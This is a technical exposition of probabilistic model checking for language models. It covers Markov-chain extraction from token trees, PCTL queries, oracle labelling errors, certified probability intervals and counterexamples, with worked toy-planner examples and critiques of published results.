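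The toy planner's τ chain has 11 states. States 0 to 4 are the start and the prefixes P, F, PF and FP. States 5 to 8 are the finished plans PE, PFE, FE and FPE, and states 9 and 10 are LOW_PROB and TRUNCATED.

```
dtmc
module planner
  s : [0..10] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=2) + 0.02:(s'=9);
  [] s=1 -> 0.70:(s'=3) + 0.27:(s'=5) + 0.03:(s'=9);
  [] s=2 -> 0.60:(s'=4) + 0.36:(s'=7) + 0.04:(s'=9);
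  [] s=3 -> 0.95:(s'=6) + 0.05:(s'=9);
  [] s=4 -> 0.90:(s'=8) + 0.07:(s'=10) + 0.03:(s'=9);
  [] s>=5 -> true;
endmodule
label "ordered"    = s=5 | s=6;
label "misordered" = s=7 | s=8;
label "low_prob"   = s=9;
label "truncated"  = s=10;
```

The fourth line moves the chain from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.90, to state 2 with probability 0.08 and to state 9 with probability 0.02. The word `true` in the last command leaves the state unchanged, which makes all the end states absorbing. The query `P=? [ F "ordered" ]` returns 0.8415.

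In the PRISM file, LLMChecker represents each state by three whole numbers instead of the text itself: the step, a unique identifier, and the text's score under some function, such as a count of gendered words. The identifier keeps different texts with the same step and score from merging into one state. Suppose the function counted finishing steps in the toy planner. PF and FP would both have step 2 and a count of 1, so without identifiers they would merge, even though the planner ends the plan with probability 0.95 after PF and 0.90 after FP. Merging the finished plans PE and PFE would not change the answer to a query about ordering, because both have the same label and nothing follows either.

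The placeholder also needs a value, and a poor choice can distort the result. Gross and colleagues used the query `P(F gender > 0)` to measure the probability of text with a male bias. If the placeholder had a positive value, the model checker would count all the unexplored probability as biased.

For large chains, a program can skip PRISM's modelling language and give PRISM plain text files, with the transitions in one file and the labels in another. The label file assigns each label a number. In an example from PRISM, the line `2: 2 4` gives state 2 the labels numbered 2 and 4.

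### Backward induction

The model checker now works from the leaves back to the root. Let V(s) be the probability of reaching an ordered plan from state s. It is 1 for every state labelled "ordered", 0 for every other end state, and otherwise the weighted average of the next states' values.

In the toy planner's τ chain, the calculation runs as follows:

- V(PF) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95
- V(FP) = 0, because no ordered plan begins with F
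- V(P) = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.935
- V(F) = 0
- V(start) = 0.90 × 0.935 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.8415

The intermediate values are also useful. Once the planner has written P, it finishes one of the explored ordered plans with probability 0.935, but after F it can't produce an ordered plan.

Kapoor and colleagues do the same calculation in their own software, one depth at a time, in time proportional to the number of states. The introductory example in PRISM's tutorial, which simulates a six-sided die with coin tosses, takes more computation because some tosses send the chain back to an earlier state. PRISM updates its approximation repeatedly until the answer changes by less than a set tolerance, and a smaller tolerance takes more rounds.

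Adding up leaf probabilities is enough for labels on finished texts, but it can give a different answer from backward induction when the label applies to an unfinished prefix. Suppose the query is whether the plan begins with a finishing step. The prefix F is enough to satisfy the query, so V(F) = 1 and V(start) = 0.08. Adding up FE, FPE and the truncated FPF would give only 0.07536, because the other 0.00464 went to LOW_PROB after F.

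## Which properties can be checked, and who labels the text?

A model checker works only with numbered states and their labels, so the oracle has to read the text and label it as, for example, biased, harmful or chemically possible. The computed probability is therefore the probability of generating text that the oracle labels as having the property.

### Four ways to label a text

**Scores.** LLMChecker gives every prefix one or more numeric scores, and the query compares them with a threshold. For example, Gross and colleagues use a sentiment score from −100 to 100 and ask for the probability that it ever reaches 30. Their gender score is positive when the text leans towards male terms and negative when it leans towards female terms. They also use Flesch Reading Ease, which depends on sentence length and syllable counts, and a score for similarity to a protected passage. All scores are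 whole numbers because the chain has discrete states, but rounding need not lose much precision. One readability query has a threshold of 5997, which suggests that they multiplied the usual score, roughly 0 to 100 for ordinary prose, by 100 before rounding.

**Grammars.** The manufacturing planner's grammar, which rejects empty chains of operations, runs on every prefix, so it has to accept unfinished text. Wadhwa and colleagues give the example of dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD. The text "2024-10" doesn't match the pattern, but a hyphen and two more digits could complete it. A grammar for prefixes should therefore accept any text that some continuation would make valid.

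**External programs.** For the molecule generator, Spieker and colleagues used RDKit, a chemistry software library. The model writes in SMILES, which represents each molecule as a string of characters, and an RDKit function checks whether each finished string can be read as a molecule. The check fails if, for instance, an atom has too many bonds. The results split the probability of SUCCESS into valid and invalid parts. Replacing the planner's ordering rule with RDKit required no other change to the pipeline, which would accept any program that returns a pass or a fail.

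**Classifiers and judge models.** No grammar defines harm or toxicity, so researchers use a neural network to label the text. Wadhwa and colleagues label toxicity with the Detoxify classifier, while Kapoor and colleagues ask a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether a continuation is harmful. Qwen2.5-7B is also one of the four models they test, so in that case it labels its own output.

A judge model has to run deterministically. If it samples its output, it may label the same text harmful in one run and harmless in the next, so the total probability of harmful texts has no definite value. Suppose a text has probability 0.3 and the judge labels it harmful 60% of the time. The total would include the 0.3 in some analyses and omit it in others. Weighting the text by 60% would add 0.18 every time, which is well defined but gives a different quantity. Greedy decoding removes most of the variation,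 and storing each label prevents rounding from changing it later. The result still depends on the version of the judge, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge of their own figures.

### Finished texts and prefixes

Some properties, such as whether a string describes a possible molecule, concern only the finished text, so the oracle needs to label only the ends of paths. Other properties depend on the partial text during generation, so the oracle has to label prefixes too.

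A score reached during generation is easy to confuse with the score of the finished text. Suppose the gender score is the number of male terms minus the number of female terms, and the model continues "The player won because" with "he beat her". The score is 1 after "he" and 0 at the end, so the run satisfies `F gender>0` even though the finished text is balanced. A longer text could satisfy both `F gender>0` and `F gender<0`, so their probabilities can add up to more than 1. A query about finished texts has to specify the last step. Gross and colleagues do this for copyright by computing the probability of reaching a state with `step=5` and `similarity>90`.

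A few prefix properties cannot be determined from the finished text. For example, Spieker and colleagues call a prefix critical if the model's probabilities for the two most likely next tokens are less than 10 percentage points apart, and the text doesn't record those probabilities. The query `P=?[F critical]` gives the probability that generation reaches at least one critical prefix.

The harm labels of Kapoor and colleagues fall somewhere in between. The judge labels only the leaves, but the trees in their search experiments are eight tokens deep, so most leaves contain only the opening of a response. Given "Sure, here is a guide to", the judge must predict the rest. The model could still refuse after that opening, or comply after one that sounds like a refusal. The computed probability is therefore that of an opening the judge labels harmful, which may differ from the probability of a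 harmful answer.

### Violations that later text cannot undo

A violation is prefix-closed if, once a prefix violates the property, every extension of that prefix does too. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes commands for the command line. A command is unsafe if it contains `rm`, which deletes files, `chmod`, which changes permissions, or the name of a sensitive system file. Once the model has written `rm`, no later token can make the command safe.

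The program can then classify the whole branch without exploring it further. In the example, the model generates `rm` first with probability 0.12, and every command that starts this way is unsafe. Without this shortcut, the program follows the branch through `rm -rf /home` to the end token. The shortcut saves three of the eight forward passes and tightens the upper bound on the probability of a safe command.

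A failed chemical validity check on a prefix doesn't settle the branch, because later characters can fix some errors. In SMILES, `C1CC` opens a ring and doesn't close it, so RDKit would reject it as a finished string. One more character gives `C1CC1`, which is cyclopropane. Other errors are permanent. The string `CC(C)(C)(C)C` gives one carbon atom five bonds, and nothing written afterwards can remove one. A program could settle such branches early if it could distinguish these errors from unfinished rings.

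The shortcut also works in the other direction. If the property is that a text contains a warning, the program can count a branch as satisfying the property as soon as the warning appears, because later text can't remove it. Until then, the branch is undecided, since a warning can still appear.

A response's toxicity score can fall as tokens are added. A classifier might score "I could kill" as toxic and "I could kill for a coffee" as harmless. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore count a response as toxic if *any* prefix of it scores at least 0.5, so later tokens can't undo a violation. In PCTL terms, they replaced a property of the finished text with `F toxic`. This means a response can be classified as toxic before it is finished, but it also counts responses that look toxic partway through and harmless at the end. The classifier also has to score every prefix in the tree, which took 73% of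 the running time.

Pattern-matching rules identify insecure code, and the method assumes that a match never disappears when more code follows. If this assumption failed for some rule, labeling a branch insecure at the first match would count some secure code as insecure.

### What PCTL adds

Queries about finished texts only require adding up leaf probabilities, so Wadhwa, Kapoor and their colleagues don't need an external model checker for them. Labels on prefixes take only slightly more work. To find the probability that a run ever enters a labelled state, a program adds up the probabilities of the first labelled prefix on each branch. A short loop can do this and can also handle `G` queries.

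The logic does more when one P operator contains another. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about painkillers, and its developer requires that whenever it states a dose, the probability that the answer includes a warning is at least 0.9:

`P>=1 [ G ("dose" => P>=0.9 [ F "warning" ]) ]`

The label "dose" marks a prefix whose last token completes the statement of a dose. The label "warning" marks every prefix that already contains a warning.

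Two invented models state a dose in every answer, using one of two equally likely wordings. Model A includes a warning with probability 0.99 after one wording and 0.85 after the other. Model B includes a warning with probability 0.92 after either wording.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a warning after wording 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Probability of a warning after wording 2 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
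| `P=?[F "warning"]` | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Nested formula | false | true |

Both models produce a warning in 92% of finished answers, so the sum over leaves can't distinguish them. The nested formula can, because it sets a requirement at each prefix where a dose appears. The model checker first uses backward induction to calculate the probability of a warning from every prefix. It then marks each dose prefix where that probability is below 0.9 and checks whether a run can reach a marked prefix. The outer part can also be written as a query, `P=?[F ("dose" & P<0.9 [F "warning"])]`, which returns the probability of reaching a marked prefix. This is 0.5 for model A and 0 for model B.

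If the "dose" label stayed on for the rest of the answer, the formula would be false for both models, because a finished answer with no warning would still carry the label, and the probability of a warning from that point is 0.

Custom code could do the same calculation, since the backward induction that Kapoor and colleagues describe already produces a value at every prefix. With PCTL, though, the developer can change the question without writing a new algorithm. This advantage is mostly theoretical so far, because the queries that Gross, Spieker, Kapoor and their colleagues report don't nest one P operator inside another.

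Results for nested formulas are also harder to transfer from the extracted chain to the model. Suppose that, after some dose prefix, the chain reaches a warning with probability 0.85 and the sink with probability 0.10. The model's true probability of reaching a warning could be as high as 0.95, so the chain may fail a test that the model would pass. The sink could also include other dose prefixes where the model fails. The soundness theorem of Spieker and colleagues covers only properties of successfully finished outputs, so it doesn't resolve these problems.

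### When the oracle is wrong

The main objection to the approach is that a rigorous calculation on unreliable labels gives an unreliable result. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that the RDKit check is "not, strictly speaking, a formal specification", although chemists use it as the standard test. They also note that their ordering rule for manufacturing plans ignores constraints such as the cost of changing tools.

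The effect of labelling errors is easy to calculate. Let H be the true probability of a harmful text. Let s be the share of that harmful probability that the oracle flags, and f the share of the harmless probability that it flags by mistake. The computed probability is then

Q = s · H + f · (1 − H)

Suppose an oracle correctly flags 90% of harmful text (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless text (f = 0.02). If the model's true probability of harm, H, is 0.5, the computed value, Q, is 0.46, which is slightly too low. If H is 0.001, Q is about 0.021, or 21 times too high, and nearly all of it comes from false positives. A model that never produced harm would still score 0.02. Exploring more of the tree doesn't correct this error, because the certified interval narrows around Q rather than H.

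A developer could try to correct for the errors by solving the equation for H, but this requires accurate values of s and f for the specific prompt. Both shares are weighted by the model's probabilities, so the classifier's accuracy on a benchmark may not apply to that prompt. If the model gives one refusal a probability of 0.3 and the classifier wrongly flags it, that single mistake adds 0.3 to the result.

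When Wadhwa and colleagues raised Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the number of prompts they classed as risky for the model Gemma-3-12B fell only from 251 to 242, out of 318, so the exact threshold matters little in this case. But this comparison can't reveal toxic texts that Detoxify confidently scores as harmless, because their scores fall below both thresholds.

String matching avoids this kind of error by checking only whether the text contains particular strings. In the privacy experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues, a response violates the constraint if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection. The program can check this reliably, but it counts a private address outside the list as safe. Even a precise rule can give the wrong label when the text is incomplete. In another experiment, they applied their code checker to drafts that reasoning models wrote before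 answering. Some drafts passed only because they stopped just before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

Wadhwa and colleagues answer the objection about unreliable oracles by noting that benchmarks and red-teaming use the same oracles, so unreliable oracles would make all benchmarking unreliable. This is a good answer to anyone who would prefer to sample outputs and label them with the same classifier, because that test also estimates Q and adds sampling error.

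But the reply doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee about harm, and oracle errors can be more serious here than in an ordinary benchmark. Model checking is especially useful for rare events, where false positives can easily outweigh the real cases. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* aims to give useful lower bounds even when the probability of harm is extremely small. If a classifier wrongly flags harmless texts with a total probability of two in a million, a lower bound of one in a million doesn't show that the model produces any harm. The tree also contains fragments and unlikely wordings that a benchmark would rarely include, and a classifier may be less accurate on them.

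The tree makes false positives easier to find because it records the probability of every flagged text, so a reviewer can read the most probable ones first. If ten texts account for 90% of the flagged probability, the reviewer can check most of the result by reading those ten. False negatives are harder to find because they are among the unflagged texts, which hold nearly all the probability when the model is mostly safe.

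## What does the computed probability prove about the model?

Even if the oracle labels every text correctly, the model checker's answer is exact only for the extracted chain. The probability in the sinks limits how far that answer can be from the language model's true probability.

### The certified interval

Spieker and colleagues state the limit as a theorem. Let M be the model with a fixed prompt and temperature, and let D be the chain extracted from it. Let φ be a property that only properly finished outputs can have, such as being an ordered plan. Then

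P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(LOW_PROB) + P_D(INVALID) + P_D(TRUNCATED)

P_D(φ) is the probability that the model checker computes, and P_M(φ) is the model's true probability. The other three terms are the probabilities of ending in each of the sinks.

This holds because every run of the model down the tree ends either in a properly finished text or in a sink. The run finishes properly if every step stays on a path that the program kept. If a step leaves those paths, the chain sends the run to a sink. Nothing leaves a sink, so each run counts exactly once.

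The lower bound holds because the program doesn't rescale probabilities, so every finished text in the chain has the same probability as in the model. Texts missing from the chain can only add to the total. For the upper bound, any missing text with the property must have gone into a sink at some step, so together these texts have at most the sinks' total probability.

If violations of the grammar are prefix-closed, no continuation of a rejected prefix can become a well-formed output. None of the probability in INVALID can then belong to φ, so a corollary removes the INVALID term. The unresolved mass is the total of the two remaining terms, LOW_PROB and TRUNCATED.

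The theorem holds however much probability the program discards, so a correct interval can still be too wide to be of much use. For the manufacturing planner trained on 1% of the data, an average of 0.128 of the probability reached SUCCESS, 0.863 went to LOW_PROB and 0.009 to INVALID. The average probability of a well-formed plan therefore lies between 0.128 and 0.991. For the version trained on 70% of the data, the interval is 0.974 to 1.

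In the toy planner's τ chain, the computed probability of an ordered plan is 0.8415 and the unresolved mass is 0.0865, so the true probability lies in [0.8415, 0.9280].

A closer look at the discarded prefixes narrows this interval. An ordered plan has exactly one P, at the beginning, and most of the discarded prefixes already break that rule. Only PFF, with a probability of 0.0252, can still end in order. The upper bound falls to 0.8415 + 0.0252 = 0.8667, so at least 0.1333 of the probability belongs to outputs that are not ordered. A direct count gives the same figure:

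| Outputs that cannot be ordered | Probability |
|---|---|
| Begin with F | 0.0800 |
| Begin with PP | 0.0270 |
| Empty plan (E) | 0.0200 |
| Begin with PFP | 0.0063 |
| Total | 0.1333 |

This improvement needs no additional forward passes. The program only has to record which tokens it discarded instead of adding them all to one sink.

It can also change a decision. Wadhwa and colleagues set a required probability and call a prompt safe if the lower bound reaches it, risky if the upper bound falls below it, and open otherwise. Suppose the factory requires 90% of plans to be ordered. The verdict is open with the interval [0.8415, 0.9280] but risky with [0.8415, 0.8667], which means the planner fails the requirement.

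### When a result of zero means little

On the toy planner's α-k chain, the computed probability of a violation is 0, although the planner breaks the ordering rule in at least 13.33% of runs. This is consistent with the theorem, because the unresolved mass is 0.1585 and the certified interval for a violation, [0, 0.1585], contains the true value. Reporting the computed probability without the unresolved mass would be a mistake.

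The computed probability is a lower bound for good and bad properties alike. Underestimating how often plans are correctly ordered is a cautious error, but underestimating how often they are misordered makes the planner look better than it is. Spieker and colleagues point out that a positive probability of violation proves that the model can violate the property, but a probability of zero doesn't prove that it can't.

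A computed probability of 0 is informative when the unresolved mass is small. Spieker and colleagues computed a misordering probability of 0 for every part in the test set with planners trained on at least 10% of the training data. At 10%, the average unresolved mass was 0.155, so the planner might still misorder up to 15.5% of its plans on average, compared with 2.6% at 70%. The 0 is therefore much stronger evidence of correct ordering for the planner trained on 70% of the data.

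A positive result needs much less exploration. The harmful texts in any part of the tree give a valid lower bound, however the program chose that part. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* therefore uses a heuristic with no guarantee of its own to search for harmful branches. If the heuristic works badly, the bound is low but still valid. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that this kind of bound can show that a model is unsafe but can never show that it is safe.

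A violation probability of 0 in the chain is conclusive despite a large unresolved mass in one situation, when the deployed decoder discards exactly the same tokens as the program at every prefix. The decoder can then never produce the unexplored texts, so the deployed system's violation probability is also 0, up to the depth that the program explored.

### How the sink's label changes the answer

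A user can obtain both ends of the interval from the model checker by changing how the query treats the sinks. For the toy planner's τ chain, the two queries are:

```
P=? [ F "ordered" ]
P=? [ F ("ordered" | "low_prob" | "truncated") ]
```

The first returns 0.8415, because a run that enters a sink fails. The second returns 0.9280, because a run that enters a sink succeeds. The same method works for an F query about unfinished prefixes. A run of the model either reaches a labelled prefix inside the explored part or leaves that part first and might reach one later.

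The sink's label matters just as much for G formulas. If the sink lacks the label "clean", every run that enters it fails `G clean`, and the result is a lower bound. If the sink has the label, a run that was clean until it left the tree counts as clean forever, and the result is an upper bound. Readers need to know whether the sink has the label to interpret a published result for a G formula.

### Reading the published numbers

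Gross and colleagues report the settings, chain size, running times and result for each of LLMChecker's queries, but not the unexplored probability. A rough substitute is the minimum explored share, which can be calculated from the settings as α^L.

| Query | α | k | L | Minimum explored, if k never binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMChecker, gender bias | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| LLMChecker, copyright | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0.59 |
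| LLMChecker, readability | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 0.006 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, harm | 0.99 | 2 | 8 | 0.92 |

The true explored share may be higher, because the last token kept usually takes the sum past α, or lower, because the condition on k can fail. When Gross and colleagues raised k above 9, the smaller Gemma model's chain grew from 499 to 9,637 states, which shows that the condition failed in at least one of LLMChecker's runs.

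In the copyright experiment, the models continued the first words of *Lolita*. The larger Gemma model reached a similarity score above 90 with probability 0.33, and the smaller one with probability 0.06. The 0.33 is a substantial finding on its own because it is a lower bound on the probability of a violation. The comparison between the models is weaker, because up to 0.41 of the smaller model's probability may be unexplored even if k never binds, so its true figure could be as high as 0.47. Gross and colleagues conclude that the larger model generated text closer to the original, which is true of the two extracted chains but not proven by these numbers for the models themselves.

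The gender results have the same problem. For Mistral-7B, the computed probability of text that leans male at some point was 0.0365, against 0.0030 for text that leans female. The unexplored share could be as large as 0.67, about 20 times the difference between those two probabilities. BERT's result was 0 for both queries, but its chain contained a single five-token path, so the zeros show only that this one continuation used no gendered terms.

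Gross and colleagues write that a result of zero verifies the absence of bias in the bounded generation process. This is correct because the bounded process is the chain. Without the word "bounded", it would be a claim about the model that the calculation can't support.

The readability query, `P(G readability > 5997)`, is the hardest to interpret. It returned 0.0158 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.0000 for Llama 2, but the settings guarantee an explored share of only 0.6%. The result also depends on the placeholder state's score, which appears in the published algorithm only as `PLACEHOLDER_VALUE`, with no number.

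The results indicate that the placeholder almost certainly counted as unreadable. The formula applies to the initial state too, and Gemma's result is not 0, so the prompt "Our story" must score above 5997. If the placeholder also scored above 5997, every run that left Llama's tree at the first token would satisfy the formula. Llama's result could then round to 0.0000 only if at most three tokens held more than 99.99% of the probability after "Our story", which is very unlikely for such an open-ended beginning.

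Both figures are then lower bounds, and the true probabilities could be far higher. The figures show that Gemma stays readable in at least 1.58% of runs, but they give no information about Llama. They don't support Gross and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma's text was slightly more readable.

Kapoor and colleagues chose a much higher α but limited k to 2. The guarantee of 0.92 fails if the two most probable tokens at some prefix have a combined probability below 99%, which is common in ordinary text. They don't report how much probability their trees retained.

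That missing figure matters when they compare models. On harmful requests with no jailbreak, they report a harmful probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. If both results come from the settings in the table and k was never the binding limit, Llama's unresolved mass would be at most 0.077 and its true harmful probability at most 0.079, so the ranking would be certain, given the judge's labels. If k did bind, Llama's upper bound could be above 0.211, and the ranking would be only plausible.

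### The most probable counterexample

When the computed probability of a violation is positive, the chain contains texts that violate the property. Spieker and colleagues extract the most probable one so that an engineer can read it. They find it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network.

Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, showed how to turn the search for the most probable path into a shortest-path problem. The probability of a path is a product, while the length of a route is a sum. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

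−log(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ) = (−log p₁) + (−log p₂) + … + (−log pₙ)

Each transition with probability p therefore gets the length −log p. Since p is at most 1, no length is negative, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires. More likely transitions are shorter, and the shortest path to a violating state is the most probable one.

The toy planner's τ chain contains two misordered plans. With natural logarithms, their lengths are:

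- FPE: 2.526 + 0.511 + 0.105 = 3.142, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0432
- FE: 2.526 + 1.022 = 3.547, after rounding, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0288

FPE has more tokens but is the shorter route, so it is the most probable misordered plan in the chain. In a prefix tree, a program could also find it by sorting the finished texts by probability, because only one path leads to each text. The shortest-path method is more useful in chains where paths merge or loop.

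For the planner trained on 1% of the data, Spieker and colleagues took the part with the highest misordering probability and extracted its most probable misordered plan. The plan has a probability of 0.0035 and begins with 5-axis grinding, a finishing operation, before any operation has shaped the part. Greedy decoding never produces this plan, so a test based on greedy outputs would miss it. The engineer can check the plan's probability without relying on the chain by running the model on each prefix of the plan and multiplying the probabilities.

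The plan is the most probable violation in the chain, but a discarded one might be more probable in the model. For example, a misordered plan that starts with a token at 0.0049, just below the default threshold, and continues almost deterministically would be more probable than this one. We can rule this out if the plan is more probable than every discarded prefix, because no text missing from the chain can be more probable than the discarded prefix it begins with. In the toy planner, the most probable discarded prefix is PP, at 0.027. FPE is more probable than that, so it is the most probable misordered plan in the model too.

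A single path often isn't enough to refute a requirement that sets a threshold. Suppose the factory allows at most 5% of plans to be misordered. FPE has a probability of 0.0432, which is within the limit, but FPE and FE together have a probability of 0.0720, so the counterexample is the pair. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) define a probabilistic counterexample as a set of finite paths with enough total probability to break the requirement. Han and colleagues build the smallest such set by adding paths from most to least probable until the total passes the threshold.

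These sets can be huge. For a protocol that elects a leader among computers in a ring, Han and colleagues found that the number of paths can grow doubly exponentially with the protocol's parameters. They compress the paths into regular expressions, each of which can describe many similar paths. A language model could cause the same difficulty, since the probability of one harmful answer may be spread across thousands of slightly different wordings.

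Prefix-closed violations allow simpler compression because one prefix can stand for all of its continuations. At least 90% of the toy planner's plans must be ordered, so the total probability of violations can be at most 0.10. Outputs that begin with F have probability 0.08 and those that begin with PP have probability 0.027, which add up to 0.107 and exceed the limit. These two prefixes are therefore a complete counterexample that an engineer can understand at a glance.

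### From one input to many

Each certified interval applies to one prompt. A manufacturer wants to know how the planner performs across all the parts it might have to make, so Spieker and colleagues combine the results into a coverage curve. For N inputs and a required probability θ, the coverage is

μ̂(θ) = (number of inputs i with P_D(φᵢ) ≥ θ) / N

Here φᵢ is the property for input i. For example, μ̂(0.9) is the fraction of tested parts for which the computed probability of an ordered plan is at least 0.9. Varying θ from 0 to 1 gives the whole curve, which never rises.

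Spieker and colleagues prove a lemma that, for the *same* inputs, the true fraction reaching θ in the model is at least the curve's value, μ̂(θ). Because P_D(φᵢ) is a lower bound, any input that reaches θ in the chain also reaches it in the model, and some inputs may reach θ only in the model.

Suppose three inputs have computed probabilities of 0.97, 0.88 and 0.60, with unresolved masses of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05. At θ = 0.9, the coverage is 1/3 because only the first input passes. The second could have a true probability as high as 0.98, but the third can't exceed 0.65, so the true fraction is either 1/3 or 2/3. Counting the inputs whose upper bounds reach θ gives the higher limit, and plotting both fractions against θ shows how much of a low score might come from pruning.

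The second curve would change how the planner's results look. At θ = 0.9, the published coverage rises from 0.252 for the version trained on 10% of the data to 0.971 for the one trained on 30%. But the 10% version's chains contained no misordered plans and nothing in INVALID. All the probability that didn't reach an ordered plan was unresolved, so the certified upper bound was 1 for every part, and the true coverage could be anywhere from 0.252 to 1. Of the training fractions Spieker and colleagues tried, 30% is the smallest at which their chains could prove that 90% of the tested parts meet the ordering requirement. A planner trained on less data may also meet it, although they present 30% as the smallest fraction at which the requirement holds across the population.

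When the property is a violation, the error instead makes the model look better than it is. A curve that counts the parts with a computed misordering probability of at most 1% would be too optimistic, because the true probabilities may be higher. A cautious version would add the unresolved probability mass to each computed probability before counting.

The lemma also covers only the inputs used in the calculation. The planner accepts 7,840 part descriptions, and Spieker and colleagues tested the 30% version on 4,312 that were not in its training or validation data. About 4,187 of them passed. If every untested part failed, only 53% of all 7,840 would pass. That is unlikely, but the lemma doesn't exclude it.

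The researchers could extend the claim to every part the planner can accept by checking the remaining 3,528, which is feasible because each one takes a second or two at most. Alternatively, if the tested inputs are a random sample of those the system will receive, the researchers could calculate a confidence interval for the rest. A random split of the parts makes the 4,312 a fair sample of unseen parts, though a factory that orders some parts far more often than others would need to weight them by how often it orders them.

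Neither is possible for the molecule generator, because its 200 prompts were short fragments of molecules that Spieker and colleagues say aren't a random sample of any real use. They therefore report the computed probabilities for those prompts without a coverage curve.

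## How can the interval be narrowed, and at what cost?

The width of a certified interval equals the probability mass the program has not resolved, so narrowing it usually requires running the network on more prefixes. Spieker and colleagues return to branches they discarded earlier. BEAVER explores the most probable open prefix next, and a third method uses the network's hidden layers to search for violations.

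### Returning to discarded branches

Spieker and colleagues start with the chain that their threshold rule produces and improve it in rounds:

1. Rank every discarded branch by its impact, which is the probability of reaching the prefix where the branch begins, times the probability of the discarded token.
2. Expand the K branches with the highest impact and attach the new subtrees to the chain.
3. Run PRISM again.

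The loop stops when LOW_PROB falls to a target or when the rounds run out. It adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which a counterexample that proves to be a false alarm shows which part of a simplified model needs more detail. The loop needs no counterexample because the ranking depends only on probability.

In the toy planner's τ chain, the discarded branches with the highest impact are PP (0.027), PFF (0.0252) and the empty plan E (0.02). Expanding E takes no forward pass because the plan is already complete, and it lowers the upper bound by 0.02 because the plan isn't ordered. PFF already has three tokens, the depth limit, so expanding it only moves its probability from LOW_PROB to TRUNCATED and leaves the interval unchanged. A loop that checks only LOW_PROB can therefore reach its target while the interval is still wide.

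Spieker and colleagues tested the loop on 50 inputs for each version of the manufacturing planner, with K = 5, five rounds and a target of 0.001. The median LOW_PROB changed as follows:

| Training data | Before | After five rounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.929 | 0.919 | 1% |
| 5% | 0.396 | 0.313 | 21% |
| 10% | 0.163 | 0.120 | 26% |
| 30% | 0.048 | 0.035 | 27% |
| 70% | 0.027 | 0.021 | 22% |

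For every version, at least three quarters of the inputs were still far above the target. Spieker and colleagues attribute the poor result at 1% to this planner spreading its probability over many improbable tokens. The small budget also matters, because five rounds with K = 5 expand only 25 branches, and under the default thresholds every discarded branch has a probability below 0.005. The total probability of the 25 branches is therefore below 0.125, so even a perfect choice of branches would have left an input that started at 0.929 above 0.80.

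They suggest lowering the token threshold τ instead. On the 70% planner, reducing τ from 0.5% to 0.1% made almost no difference, and reducing it to 0.01% cut LOW_PROB from 2.5% to 1.9%. LOW_PROB stayed at 1.9% even when they lowered the path floor ρ to 10⁻⁶. This remainder, which they call irreducible, is irreducible only at these thresholds. A program that explored further would resolve more of it, though each pass would resolve less than the one before.

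For the molecule generator, the reported averages suggest that truncation does not account for most of the unresolved mass, although the paper says it does and therefore expects refinement or a greater depth limit to help. TRUNCATED averaged 0.018 over all 200 prompts, and SUCCESS averaged 0.248 over the 90 prompts that produced at least one valid molecule. Even if all the truncated probability belonged to those 90 prompts, it would average only 0.04 there, so an average of at least 0.71 must have gone to LOW_PROB or INVALID. A greater depth limit would recover little of that.

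### Expanding the most probable prefix first

The impact of a discarded branch is the probability of the prefix it begins with. BEAVER ranks prefixes by the same probability, but does so from the first forward pass.

Wadhwa and colleagues store the explored prefixes in a tree that they call a token trie. Its leaves form the frontier, which has three groups: complete responses that have the property, complete responses that lack it, and unresolved leaves. An unresolved leaf is either an unfinished prefix or a complete response that the oracle hasn't labelled yet. The bounds follow directly:

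lower bound = total probability of the responses that have the property

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved leaves

At each step, the program takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a complete response, the oracle labels it without a forward pass. Otherwise the program runs the network once and adds every possible next token as a new unresolved leaf. It stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a tolerance ε, or when it has used up its budget. The bounds are valid after every step, so a user can stop at any time.

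On the toy planner, with "ordered" as the property and ε = 0.028, the search takes nine steps:

| Step | Leaf | Probability | Action | Forward passes so far | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 1 | expand | 1 | [0, 1] |
| 2 | P | 0.90 | expand | 2 | [0, 1] |
| 3 | PF | 0.63 | expand | 3 | [0, 1] |
| 4 | PFE | 0.5985 | label: ordered | 3 | [0.5985, 1] |
| 5 | PE | 0.243 | label: ordered | 3 | [0.8415, 1] |
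| 6 | F | 0.08 | expand | 4 | [0.8415, 1] |
| 7 | FP | 0.048 | expand | 5 | [0.8415, 1] |
| 8 | FPE | 0.0432 | label: misordered | 5 | [0.8415, 0.9568] |
| 9 | FE | 0.0288 | label: misordered | 5 | [0.8415, 0.9280] |

The first three steps leave the interval at [0, 1], because expanding a leaf only divides its probability among its children, and the bounds don't move until the oracle labels something. After step 9 the most probable unresolved leaf is PP, at 0.027, so the search stops. In this small example, it reaches the same interval as the τ chain and uses the same five forward passes.

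An ordering violation in a prefix remains in every continuation, so the program could also test unfinished prefixes. It would then reject F after the first pass, and PP and PFP as soon as they appeared. With these tests, three passes would give [0.8415, 0.8867], which is narrower than the interval from five passes without them. Labelling the empty plan also requires no pass and would lower the upper bound to 0.8667.

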